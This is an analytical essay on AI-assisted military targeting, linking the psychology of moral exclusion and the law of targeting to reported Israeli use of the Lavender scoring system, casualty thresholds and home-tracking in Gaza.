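# Moral exclusion and accountability in AI-assisted military targeting

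## Moral exclusion, the law of targeting and AI decision support

AI-assisted military targeting is the use of software, much of it trained by machine learning, to find, rank or describe people and places that an armed force may then attack. Usually the software proposes targets and a human approves them. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in the Middle East under a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. Armed forces value it because it is fast and can process large volumes of intelligence, and some argue that it makes strikes more accurate. Critics say it has made killing civilians easier.

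That argument is about how a civilian whom the law protects can still be disregarded in practice. No one in it claims that civilians are legitimate targets, and the armed forces concerned say they follow the laws of war, which protect civilians. But someone may list a civilian as a fighter, or a planner may accept his death as a consequence of hitting another man. An old record about his building may go unchecked, or his death may go unrecorded. Social psychologists study something similar, which they call moral exclusion.

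### Moral exclusion

Later writers quote the definition that the social psychologist Susan Opotow (1990) gave in *Moral exclusion and injustice*. Moral exclusion occurs when people see an individual or group as outside the "boundary in which moral values, rules, and considerations of fairness apply". People outside it seem to be nonentities, expendable or undeserving, so harming them seems acceptable or even just. Opotow meant the definition to be broad, covering harms from genocide to discrimination. Haslam (2006), in the research review *Dehumanization*, extends it to indifference to other people's suffering.

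According to Haslam's summary, social conflict and a feeling of having no connection with the people concerned both promote moral exclusion. The signs can be mild. Opotow described psychological distance, seeing others as objects or not seeing them at all, and condescension, treating them as inferior or childlike. She also described technical orientation, a focus on efficiency and mechanical routine. Technical orientation matters most for targeting because it requires no hatred. A humane staff officer working through a list of proposed targets under time pressure may never think about who is in the buildings.

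Opotow (2001) later tied exclusion to impunity in *Reconciliation in Times of Impunity*, arguing that a moral outlook that makes violence against a group look appropriate also excuses the people who commit it. On her account, excluded people can be subjected to procedures and outcomes that would be unacceptable for anyone inside the boundary. This suggests a rough way to test a targeting procedure, by asking whether the force would use it if its own civilians lived in the building. *Political Violence as Moral Exclusion* (Ofreneo and de Vela, 2006) quotes a list of grounds for exclusion from Opotow that includes ethnicity, religious identity, political affiliation, gender and age. Soldiers often use gender and age, rightly or wrongly, to guess who is a fighter.

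*Justice seems not to be for all*, a review article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes one of the best-known experiments on moral exclusion. Opotow gave participants one of two versions of a textbook passage about a beetle. One version said the beetle pollinated plants and killed pests, benefiting humans by $1 billion a year. The other said it ate crops and stored grain, costing humans the same amount. Participants who read the harmful version were less willing to protect the beetle. They extended fairness to it only when the conflict was mild, with humans having a doubtful need for its habitat. Seeing the beetle as similar to themselves also helped only in those conditions. If this carries over to people, appeals to common humanity will work worst in wartime, when conflict is most severe.

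It is uncertain whether the psychology of moral exclusion carries over to military targeting. *Morality, Group Dynamics, and Inter- and Intragroup Attitudes* (Nariman, 2023) reports that, in a representative sample of 1,015 Hungarians, moral exclusion helped account for the link between authoritarian attitudes and an intention to discriminate against Roma and Jews. But the survey measured everything at once, so it cannot establish causation, and discrimination is very different from an air strike. In-Mind notes that researchers have mostly applied the concept to milder responses, such as recommending punishment or supporting discriminatory policies, although its appeal lies in explaining extreme harm. The psychology therefore provides a vocabulary and some plausible mechanisms for the targeting cases, but it does not predict what a targeting officer will do.

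Nariman also distinguishes moral exclusion from dehumanisation and moral disengagement, while granting that the concepts overlap heavily. Dehumanisation denies people human qualities. Moral disengagement weakens the perpetrator's sense of responsibility for a harmful act. An officer who says that the machine chose the target may have disengaged in this way and still believe that the victim's life mattered.

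Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2011), in *Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion*, pointed out that researchers had been using the term for two different beliefs. One is that moral principles do not apply to the target at all, so justice is irrelevant. The other is that moral principles do apply to the target and justify the harm, or justify withholding the good treatment that others receive. Olson and colleagues call the second case principled harm-doing, in which the person doing the harm sees it as right but outside observers disagree. Two experiments produced evidence compatible with each belief, and preliminary evidence that the two beliefs have different causes.

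The distinction between principled harm-doing and exclusion from moral principles matters in war because killing some people is lawful. An officer can approve a strike on an enemy fighter without placing him outside the rules, which permit the killing but forbid attacking him once he surrenders or a wound puts him out of action. If somebody has mistakenly listed a baker as a fighter, an officer who believes wholeheartedly in protecting civilians may still kill him by applying a sound rule to false information. This resembles principled harm-doing, except that an outside observer would accept the officer's principle and reject only the information. An officer who knows that the man is a baker and does not care has excluded him from moral principles in the full sense.

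The two officers require different remedies. The trusting officer needs better evidence about the baker and some reason to doubt the list. Reminding him that civilians matter will achieve nothing, since he already agrees. A superior, a lawyer or a court would have to stop the indifferent officer even if his evidence were flawless.

A civilian death in a strike does not prove moral exclusion, because people make honest mistakes after careful checks and the law allows some civilian deaths that the attacker foresees. The concept also describes how people perceive other people, and a database has no perceptions. Critics who speak of exclusion by a targeting process are therefore extending the concept to arrangements in which nobody may have formed any view of the victim. Opotow's technical orientation gives that extension some support.

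### The three legal duties, on one building

The main treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but both accept its core duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Both countries contest some of the details of these duties.

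In a hypothetical case, intelligence suggests that an enemy unit is directing rocket fire from two ground-floor rooms in a four-storey block of flats. Eleven people live upstairs.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. A block of flats is ordinarily a civilian object. It becomes a military one if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A block that houses a working command post probably meets that test for as long as the unit is there. The residents living above the post remain civilians, and nobody may aim at them. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Membership of an armed group removes it for longer, but lawyers disagree about how much longer.

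Suppose there is also a caretaker, who carries boxes of what may be radio parts or bread into the ground-floor rooms every morning. Under the protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and places of worship when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them. The protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. On ratifying it, the United Kingdom declared that it read the rule as applying only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. For some years the Pentagon's law of war manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption, but a July 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. None of these texts gives a percentage, so a software score for the caretaker's likelihood of being a fighter has no legal meaning, and somebody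 has to decide what score ends the doubt.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose the planners expect a night strike to kill eight of the eleven residents. The commander must weigh those deaths against the value of stopping the rocket fire. The two have no common measure, and reasonable commanders can reach different conclusions. Whether the decision was lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time, not on how many people the strike actually killed.

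So the commander must count the residents' expected deaths, but those deaths do not by themselves rule out the attack. Because the calculation counts civilian deaths, proportionality also depends on distinction. If an analyst wrongly lists two of the residents as fighters, the expected civilian toll drops from eight to six, and the commander's assessment omits two civilians however carefully it weighs the other six deaths.

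Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. For the block of flats, that means confirming that the unit is still in the ground-floor rooms, perhaps with fresh imagery or a second source, and considering a smaller bomb or a strike at mid-morning, when most residents are out. The attacker must give the residents an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and must call the strike off if it becomes apparent that the unit has gone. "Feasible" means practicable in the conditions of the moment. AI can make more checking feasible, for example by searching recent imagery in seconds, but a tool that produces targets faster than a staff can examine them leaves less time for each, unless the commander slows the strikes to allow for the checking.

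### The targeting cycle and where software enters it

Armed forces organise this work as a targeting cycle, which American joint doctrine divides into six phases. A commander sets objectives. Staff then develop targets by finding and identifying them, checking them against other intelligence and ranking them. Analysts match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces. A unit plans and carries out the mission, ideally with a final check that the target is still valid. Finally, the staff assess the result and use what they learn in the next cycle. The process can be slow and well documented when the target is a building that has been under surveillance for weeks, but the same steps are reduced to a few exchanges between people at screens when it is a vehicle that may be gone in ten minutes.

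*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that experts built by hand. Machine learning replaced much of this manual work with training on large datasets. The paper distinguishes two tasks that public debate tends to conflate, intelligence processing and target nomination. In intelligence processing, software turns raw material into something an analyst can use. The American company Primer, for example, markets a tool that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. In target nomination, software proposes particular people or places for attack. The Israeli system Lavender ranks people, and a companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures.

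Some products are hard to classify as either intelligence or targeting tools. Palantir, another American company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines satellite, radar and social-media data, and says it can alert operators when conditions they have set are met. Such an alert is intelligence, but it can also be the first step in a strike.

Wood and colleagues observe that software used for briefings and software used to nominate targets can make exactly the same error, such as misreading a dialect phrase as a threat. The consequences of the error differ, however. Nomination also lets people delegate the gravest part of the work, deciding who might live or die. Even where a human makes the whole decision, the way the interface presents a recommendation can incline that person to accept it. Psychologists call the general tendency to accept a machine's output without enough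 checking automation bias.

An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision-support system, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Such weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, for instance, homes in on enemy radars. Ukrainian firms now sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. Wood and colleagues argue that the main worry with this limited kind of autonomy is reliability. Their example is a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images, equivalent to a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second. A decision-support system can be quite accurate and still cause problems because of how people use it.

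In the example of the block of flats, a decision-support system might flag the ground-floor rooms, estimate the number of residents and suggest a weapon, and an officer would then approve or reject the strike. With an autonomous weapon, someone might send a drone into the district to attack rocket launchers, and the drone would select which launcher to attack. The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, treats automation as a matter of degree, from systems that offer options for humans to accept or reject to systems that act without real-time authorisation. It also notes a concern in the earlier literature that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". An officer with a few seconds per target may have no practical chance to use their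 legal power to reject a strike.

### Four points where a protected person can drop out

Comparing the law with the targeting cycle shows four points at which a legally protected person can be left out of consideration.

1. Identification. The caretaker goes onto a list as a fighter, or the flats go into a database as a barracks. Every later step then treats the entry as settled.
2. Weighing. The planners know that the residents are civilians, but a standing allowance for civilian deaths, or a careless estimate of who is at home, means that their lives hardly affect the decision.
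3. Checking. The original intelligence was sound when someone gathered it. The unit has since moved out, and nobody looks again before the strike.
4. Counting afterwards. The residents die, and the assessment records a destroyed command post. With no civilian deaths on file, the force has no error to investigate and nothing to correct in its next estimate.

These points organise the cases. They are not an established theory, and they do not fully match the psychology. People who care a great deal about civilians can still misidentify them, whereas a failure at weighing is closer to what Opotow described. One strike can go wrong at several points, and a mistake at identification is especially likely to carry through to the casualty count, because a force that listed the caretaker as a fighter will tend to record the death as a fighter's.

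### Three senses of accountability

The debate over AI in targeting raises concerns about the people who make decisions as well as about victims. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, finds two strands in the ethical literature. One holds that people must not become mere objects of calculation, and the other that decisions affecting fundamental rights must come from human deliberation for which someone is accountable. It also warns of "agency laundering", a term it takes from the philosopher Alan Rubel for distancing oneself from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. Others fear a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly to blame for a harm because a machine contributed to the decision.

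"Accountable" has three separate meanings in these debates, and a force can be accountable in one sense but not the others. Suppose the strike on the flats went ahead and killed the caretaker and four residents, but the enemy unit had left two days earlier.

Accountability can mean that someone with authority explains who approved the strike, what the software recommended, what the officers checked and why they believed the unit was there. If the system kept no record of the data behind its recommendation, even an honest commander may be unable to give this explanation.

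Accountability can also mean legal liability, either for an individual in a criminal court or for the state under international law. A full explanation may show that the officers made a reasonable mistake, so nobody is criminally liable. A court may also convict a commander who never explains anything.

Accountability can also mean repairing the harm by acknowledging the deaths, paying compensation, treating the injured and rebuilding the flats. The United States has often made condolence payments to families in Iraq and Afghanistan without admitting legal fault. For the families upstairs, any repair depends on the force first recording that they were there.

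## Lavender: scoring people as suspected fighters in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to officers who worked with it, scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Men with high enough scores became candidates for attack. The Israeli military rejects much of this account. If the officers are right, civilians were excluded from moral consideration at identification, the earliest of the four points, and the later steps did little to reverse this.

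Most public information about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew mainly on the same interviews, which Abraham shared before publication, so the two reports amount to one body of testimony.

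In December 2024, the Washington Post published a second account, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which the NZ Herald republished. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people. Many of them were anonymous too, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Outsiders cannot tell whether some of them had also spoken to Abraham.

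### From surveillance data to an approved name

The officers said that Lavender analysed mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list phone locations, call records, drone and camera footage, payments and family ties among the data Israel holds. Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, base their account of the inputs on the journalism, not on access to the software.

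Engineers then gave the software records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, as training examples. The method was probably positive-unlabelled learning, which Human Rights Watch (2024) identified from a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The organisation believes that the tool in the talk was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. In this method, the software receives a small group of people with a confirmed label, here "member", and a much larger unlabelled group. It identifies traits that distinguish the first group and searches for them in the second.

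Such software has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so its designers have to assume that known members resemble unknown ones. That assumption looks weak for Lavender, which was supposed to find junior members. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

The training label was also loosely defined. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If software learns a rescue worker's pattern of calls as an example of a militant's, it will tend to flag other rescue workers.

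Lavender gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Three people told Dwoskin that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. All of these signs except the Hamas files also appear in a 2021 book on military AI by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200. Frequent moves may help identify militants in peacetime, but changing address became ordinary after 13 October 2023, when Israel ordered the whole population of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 refined the algorithm during the first weeks of the war, but there is no public information on whether it corrected for displacement.

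Someone has to choose a cut-off before a score can classify anybody. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the Unit 8200 officer said in the 2023 talk. B. told +972 Magazine that during the war, officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when too few people scored high enough, while commanders shouted at them for more targets.

The last step was human approval. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that Lavender had been right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings have no women and any woman on the list had to be a mistake.

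B. spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was male, sometimes by listening to a voice. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, all of whom would pass this check. After the check, the military estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, and then often struck the man's home.

Dwoskin describes more varied practice. Officers had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military cut this to one at the outset of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which supports B. on that point. But the investigation reports that vetting recommendations from Lavender and its companion system, the Gospel, took between three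 minutes and five hours, well above B.'s 20 seconds. Practice probably differed between units and from week to week, so 20 seconds is not a reliable average for the whole army.

Soldiers also used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with images in the Lavender database. This would catch some of the errors caused by borrowed phones, because a match shows that the man in the photograph is the man on the list. But a match cannot establish that he belongs on the list, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that these men were still active members.

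### What the reported figures imply

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had at one stage flagged about 37,000 people. If 10% of the flags were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds per person, one officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to review the whole list.

These results are no more reliable than the figures used to calculate them. The 37,000 figure is the peak number of people flagged, not the number attacked. The sample also adds some uncertainty, because if it contained 300 people, sampling error would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

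The reviewers' standard for a correct identification matters more. According to +972 Magazine, they checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it and still legally be a civilian. If the reviewers counted such people as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people flagged were not lawful targets.

The size of Hamas's military wing is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. The Guardian reports that prewar American and Israeli estimates put the wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000 people. A list of 37,000 that was 90% correct would contain 33,300 real members, more than the entire wing. Islamic Jihad's fighters, whom the estimates leave out, may account for the difference, or the estimates may have been too low. The sample may also have come from a stricter list than the one that reached 37,000.

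### Lowering the threshold

A threshold affects the error rate because fighters are a small minority of the population. The following numbers are invented and describe no real system. Suppose software scores 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are members of an armed group and 470,000 are civilians. Lowering the threshold from a high setting raises the share of members it detects from 80% to 95%, and the share of civilians it wrongly flags from 2% to 6%.

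| Invented example | High threshold | Lower threshold | Men added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 24,000 | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,400 | 28,200 | 18,800 |
| All men flagged | 33,400 | 56,700 | 23,300 |
| Members as a share of those flagged | 72% | 50% | 19% |

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the software would wrongly flag 9,400 of 470,000 civilian men. To produce a list that was 90% correct while detecting 80% of the members, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.6% of civilians.

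Lowering the threshold turns another 18,800 civilians into targets, though they have done nothing new. About four in five of the men added by the lower threshold are civilians, and this figure, in the last column, is the one that matters for the law. A commander who hears only that half the list are members might think the case for each man is evenly balanced. Checking that each target is male would remove nobody from this list. Human Rights Watch objects that scores of this kind reverse the legal presumption of civilian status.

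Officers could also enlarge the target class by broadening the definition of a member. B. said that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. B. thought these people did not really endanger soldiers and were not worth the bombs. If reviewers check a sample using the same broad definition, they will mark these people as correctly identified, and the reported accuracy will stay high while the list includes more civilians.

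### The military's account

The Israeli military's fullest reply is a statement that The Guardian printed whole as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says it is not a list of people eligible for attack. The military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and confirm that he meets the legal definition. It also says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its policy on this did not change during the war.

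A few days later a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024). The military later told the Washington Post that such tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

Some of the statement is compatible with what the officers said, because it sets out what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. An army can require analysts to examine every target even if nobody in some operations rooms follows the rule. But the officers also said that the army had approved the shortcut.

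The military's denial that it uses prediction is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In the 2023 talk, Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their similarity to known ones. Dwoskin's sources described the same kind of score. The military may mean that a score is one entry among many in a database and that only an analyst identifies anyone. The Unit 8200 officer also stressed that people make the decisions.

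The evidence for a scoring tool with an adjustable threshold therefore comes from the military's own officers as well as from anonymous ones. The list of 37,000, the 90% sample and the 20 seconds come only from the six interviews. Some of the six interviewees defended the practice, which makes it harder to dismiss their testimony as that of disgruntled soldiers.

The sources did not agree on everything. One said that mass strikes on junior suspects lasted only a week or two, before the army stopped them to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with the approval of the lists about two weeks into the war, or with another source's recollection that everyone Lavender had marked became a target some weeks later. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *Naza*, a documentary based on soldiers' accounts, but it is not an independent check because it comes from the same journalist.

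*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Logs could settle most of the dispute if they recorded each man's score, the threshold in use that day, the evidence the analyst opened and how long the analyst took, but no such logs are public.

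### Whether the work erodes restraint

In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz argue that systems like these wear down the people who use them. They were writing about the Gospel, before anyone had reported on Lavender, but their argument applies at least as well to software that scores people. Operators are unlikely to know what data such a system draws on, how its designers measured success or how each update affects its accuracy. Under time pressure, people also tend to prefer acting to holding back. Renic and Schwarz conclude that a human in the loop is little comfort, and that what matters is whether the people there are still committed to restraint.

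To explain how that commitment fails, they use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of three processes that weaken inhibitions against mass violence. In authorisation, a person defers to authority and acts without really making a decision. Routinisation divides the work into technical tasks, so moral questions seldom come up. Dehumanisation makes moral rules seem not to apply to the victims.

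The Lavender testimony best supports routinisation. B. handled dozens of names a day and felt like a stamp of approval. Another officer saw the number of attacks fall and added some 1,200 people to a tracking system, which struck him as a serious decision only in retrospect. The testimony also gives some support to authorisation, since the sources said the army expected them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, but the officer added those 1,200 names on his own initiative.

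Evidence of dehumanisation is weaker. One source called the junior suspects "garbage targets", but he was talking about their military value. He thought bombing these suspects was more ethical than flattening evacuated tower blocks as a deterrent, so he was still making moral comparisons.

It is harder to show that Lavender caused the loss of restraint. According to B., officers attacked almost without considering civilian harm in the first week, before the army had approved Lavender's lists for general use. Other sources described hysteria and a wish for revenge after Hamas's attack of 7 October. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, attributes the loss of restraint to Israel's leaders. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force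 had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets. Ben Daniel regards the war as genocide and argues that AI gave the leaders the means to carry out their intent.

B.'s defence of the software contradicts Renic and Schwarz. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software that feels no grief could restrain an angry staff if somebody calm controls the threshold. But by B.'s account, the people who lowered the threshold were under constant pressure to find more targets.

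The reports therefore support a narrower claim than Renic and Schwarz make. Lavender let the military apply an already permissive policy to tens of thousands of people, through a routine that gave officers few occasions to object. Nobody has compared these officers with others who did the same job without the software, which would be necessary to show that the work itself eroded their restraint.

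### Which meaning of moral exclusion fits

The officers in these reports knew that roughly one name in ten on the list was wrong, but not which names. A source said the army treated mistakes statistically, so an officer who was unsure about a particular man could go ahead because the list was good enough overall. Other officers may have simply believed the list, like the trusting officer who believes a false entry about a baker.

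Another source defended this by saying that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time. The policy may save effort on unimportant fighters, but the legal duty to verify a target exists largely to protect people who are not fighters, and they need the check whatever rank the software wrongly gives them. Under this policy, a baker misidentified by Lavender would get a proper review if it labelled him a battalion commander, but only 20 seconds if it labelled him a private.

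This comes close to moral exclusion as Opotow first defined it, and to the technical orientation she described. Officers' talk of revenge is some evidence for the stronger belief that moral principles do not cover Palestinians at all, but those officers were describing the mood and the policy on casualties, not the scoring. If analysts did examine every name independently, as the military says, neither meaning of moral exclusion fits this stage, and the wrong listings were ordinary mistakes.

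### Whether a human-made list would differ

Dwoskin reports that before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. +972 Magazine's sources said that lists of people to kill contained a few dozen senior operatives. In his book, Sariel complained of a "human bottleneck" in this process. The bottleneck also protected civilians because staff could not process many names, and a 10% error rate on a list of 50 would mean five people wrongly listed.

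But the earlier lists were small because of policy as well as method. If commanders had told analysts to compile tens of thousands of names by hand, under the same pressure, they would probably have relied on similar clues about contacts and phones, and their lists might have been worse. No error rate for the old human process is public, so nobody can say whether 10% was an improvement.

Staffing figures cast doubt on one source's justification for the brief checks, that war leaves no time to build a case against every target. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre early in the war. If all of them had worked only on the 37,000 names, reviewing each name for an hour would have taken about 15 eight-hour shifts per soldier. They had other duties, so the reviews would have taken longer, but they could still have been done within weeks.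 The 20-second check therefore reflected the pace commanders wanted more than any limit the software imposed.

A human-made list would still differ from Lavender's in two ways. It has no score threshold that an officer can lower to add thousands of names when targets run short, and each entry was written by someone who can be asked to explain it. Human Rights Watch says that outsiders and users cannot scrutinise how such software reaches its results, but Dwoskin's sources said that an analyst could at least click through to the information behind a prediction. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who wanted to recheck Lavender's names could not tell which ones they were.

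## How many civilian deaths were allowed per target in Gaza

Soldiers and officials who planned Israeli strikes say that their orders set in advance how many civilians they could kill in order to kill an approved target. Early in the war, they say, the limit was as high as 20 for a junior fighter. The planners knew that the people around the target were civilians and approved strikes that they expected to kill some of them, which differs from wrongly listing someone as a fighter.

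### Estimates and thresholds

Before striking a building, planners estimate how many civilians are inside and how many of them the chosen weapon will probably kill. The estimate of people inside can come from drone footage, phone data or records of who lives there. The estimate of deaths depends on the bomb, the time of day and how the building is made. If that estimate is below a set threshold, an officer of a given rank can approve the strike. Above the threshold, that officer has to ask someone more senior or drop the plan.

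In the hypothetical case, the planners expected a night strike on the block of flats to kill eight residents. If the threshold were zero, the request would go up the chain of command, but if it were 20, a mid-ranking officer could approve it. The threshold does not determine whether eight deaths would be excessive.

Armed forces measured war in numbers long before they had AI. During the Vietnam War, the American military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Its inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated, and the scores left out much of what was happening in the villages. Critics coined the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary of the time, for the habit of trusting what can be measured and ignoring the rest. In the same era, the United States began using "collateral damage" as a euphemism for civilian harm.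 American planners developed methods of estimating this harm, first for infrastructure and later for deaths.

After 2001, planners increasingly used software, including a program nicknamed Bugsplat, to estimate civilian deaths. American commanders worked under a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which they needed higher approval. It was reportedly 30 in the invasion of Iraq, and sometimes zero in later operations. Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of military law, explains that the value was meant to send difficult decisions to higher authorities, not to define a lawful number of deaths. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine as ineffective.

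Critics of such values worry about anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first number given. An officer who knows that he may accept 20 deaths could regard 12 as a good result and stop looking for a way to reduce the toll to three. The law requires him to look for ways to reduce the harm first, and then to weigh only the harm he cannot feasibly avoid.

### The orders of October 2023

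*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) gives the fullest account of the Israeli limits. Kingsley and his New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and verified the orders with officers who knew their contents. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, allowing no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. The order made the highest level standard. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians before they could approve it. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but rarely 10 or more.

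Other testimony gives similar figures. Two of the officers who described Lavender said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, where it had previously allowed none, according to the text archived by the AI Incident Database. In the article republished by the NZ Herald, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a senior fighter. The accounts differ on the old limits, perhaps because they concern different kinds of target, but they all describe a steep rise.

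On the evening of 8 October, a second order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials told Kingsley the order was a precaution that capped the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read the limit as a quota to fill. The high command removed the limit two days after the order, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

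The rules later became stricter. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024, they needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer.

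Two Israeli strikes on one family show how the rules changed. In 2014, before Israel bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, officers telephoned two neighbours and the air force then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. The new orders gave more weight to killing the target than to sparing the people around him. On 10 October 2023, a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' house without warning while he was visiting, killing him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour. Nobody has published how many deaths the planners expected from the 2023 strike.

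### Estimating who was inside

A limit on expected deaths protects people only if the estimate is reasonably accurate. The most careful officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of everyone who had lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. For low-ranking targets early in the war, officers often didn't have time for these checks.

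Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that they instead routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If three-quarters of a sector's residents seemed to have left, they would count a house with 16 prewar residents as holding four people.

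The model could badly undercount the people in a house, because displaced families crowd into the houses that are still standing. On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a tunnel in Zeitoun, a largely depopulated part of Gaza City, and hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers said that 52 were inside, and that at least 42 of them died. Kingsley estimated that the model would have produced a figure of only a handful of people. The phone network had also gone down several hours earlier, so even a search for individual phones might have found nobody.

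Human Rights Watch likewise objects that phone data leaves out people whose phones have no power or signal, so commanders may wrongly conclude that an area is almost empty. By contrast, a senior Israeli military source in 2023 described a "very accurate" measure of evacuation that showed officers green, yellow or red, like a traffic light. Dwoskin's sources also mentioned software that combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage, which should detect some of the people missing from phone data.

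Eleven officers involved in selecting targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its reviews after strikes. Without those counts, Israeli officers had almost no way to check the model or learn from experience which description was right. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November onwards.

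### Finding men at home and finding more buildings

Many of these estimates concerned family homes, because the army chose to attack junior fighters there. +972 Magazine's sources described an automated system called "Where's Daddy?" that tracked listed men and signalled when they entered their family's house. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), an officer called A. said the army bombed men at home "without hesitation, as a first option".

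Public accounts do not explain how the system worked. Kingsley describes a common but unnamed method in which software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the software flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. This kind of matching does not require machine learning.

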